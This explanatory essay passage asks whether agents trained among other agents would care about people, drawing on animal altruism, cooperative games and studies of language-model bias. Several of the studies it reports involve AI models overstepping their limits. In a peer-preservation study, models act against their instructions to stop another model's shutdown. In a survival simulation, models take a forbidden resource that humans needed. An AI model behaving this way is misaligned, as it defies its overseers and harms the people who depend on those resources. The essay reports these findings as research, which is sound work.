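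Agents from the warlike state would be devoted to one another but dangerous to outsiders, which would obviously include people. However, this result depends on groups competing through war. In Hermsen's simulation, altruistic colonies spread because they lasted longer and split more often, without any inherited hostility. Designers using group selection could likewise score each group separately instead of letting groups fight over territory.

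### Human concern for strangers and animals

Human concern often extends beyond the relationships evolutionary biologists use to explain it. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries. Employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the time if the wallet held no money and 51 percent if it did. In three of the countries, the researchers also varied whether the wallet contained a key, which was valuable only to the owner. Employees reported wallets with a key more often, so they seem to have cared about the stranger's loss as well as about not feeling like thieves.

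People also nurse injured birds and grieve for their dogs, although the birds will never help them in return. A likely reason is that large eyes and cries of distress trigger parental and social drives even when they come from another species. Like revenge, this concern extends beyond its original function. The drives of artificial agents might also extend beyond the pressures that produced them.

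Human concern for animals is a mixed precedent. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, even though many who eat them would be upset to see a pig suffer. Concern that extends beyond its original function is also more likely to survive when it requires little sacrifice. Our ancestors probably lost little by occasionally feeling sorry for an animal. Agents that dealt with people all day and sacrificed something each time would lose much more, so if they were still competing with less generous agents, selection would act against their concern.

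### Agents that play with people

Agents trained only with other agents can learn to work well with people, depending on their training partners. Micah Carroll and colleagues (2019) tested agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by self-play worked together very well but did much worse with people, because they had learned to expect a partner that played as they did.

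DJ Strouse and colleagues largely solved this problem in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained a varied set of agents by self-play and saved copies of each at several stages, so that the set included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to cook with all of them. This agent scored higher with people than agents trained by other methods, including one trained with a model of human players, and people preferred it as a partner.

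The two cooks share a score, so these experiments measure coordination rather than concern for the partner. In the game Coins, the players' interests conflict, because taking a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose points. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), McKee and colleagues had 501 people play Coins with trained agents. People's preferences depended on how warm and competent an agent seemed, not only on how many points they earned with it. But any agents that valued a partner's points did so because the researchers had written that into the reward.

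In all these games, a human player has the same kind of on-screen body and the same possible moves as an artificial one. An agent that had learned to be considerate towards anything that looked like a co-player would be considerate towards the human too. The experiments therefore don't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Cannell over how an agent would respond to people who look and act unlike anything it met in training.

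### Whether language models favour other AI

Researchers have compared how language models treat people and other AI systems. The results show whether current models already favor one over the other, but they are only indirect evidence about drives that form among agents, because these models learned from human writing.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between pairs of products, scientific papers and films based on their descriptions. Each pair was the same item described twice, once by a person and once by a model. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

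| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is large for products and smaller or absent elsewhere. The comparison with people is rough because it rests on 13 research assistants, and the models tested are now obsolete. Laurito and colleagues suggest that if companies let models choose suppliers or job applicants, people who can't afford AI help with their writing could be chosen less often.

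Models could prefer AI-written text without any loyalty to other AI systems, because nobody told them who had written what. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model preferred its own writing. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and each model's general liking for AI writing. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make a difference larger than about 4 points unlikely. The models seem to share a taste in prose, which is different from recognising and favouring their own kind.

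Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They told 64 language-model agents which of two groups each belonged to and had them split points between two recipients. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group, as people do even when the groups are meaningless. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. The researchers think the models learned both the group bias and a norm of treating humans fairly from their training. The norm applies only if a model believes it is dealing with a human, and the bias can return when the model is unsure.

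*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that every model tested would sometimes act against its instructions to keep another model from being shut down. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with some of the same models, found no significant difference between how models protected other models and how they protected a human employee who might be fired. The models were more protective of agents they had worked with successfully, so the behaviour may be closer to loyalty to a colleague than to favouritism towards AI.

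Models can also refuse to harm an AI for people's benefit. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 older models dilemmas that set an android's life against human interests. When they had to sacrifice either an android or a human, every model saved the human at least 94 percent of the time. But when they had to shoot an android to get information that would protect people, seven of the 12 usually refused. Li and colleagues consider this inconsistent. It may instead reflect a reluctance to kill, since many people who would let one person die to save others would refuse to shoot someone for the same purpose. Repeating the shooting dilemma with a human in the android's place would help separate the two explanations.

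In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed 11 models in a survival simulation where they could cooperate or take a forbidden resource that humans needed. Some models behaved ethically throughout and some were exploitative, but many became less considerate of humans as resources ran short. Adding a system that imitated guilt and satisfaction made the agents cooperate more and take the forbidden resource less often. People designed this system, as they did the guilt in Cleanup.

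Animals provide a test of concern for those who can't repay it. *HarvestBench* (2026) had nine models control a vehicle and recorded whether they would give something up to avoid running over animals. GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4 percent of them, while the much older GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8 percent. The models spared farm animals more often than wild ones, which suggests they were partly protecting property. Without the part of the instructions that mentioned moral behaviour, the models almost always ran the animals over.
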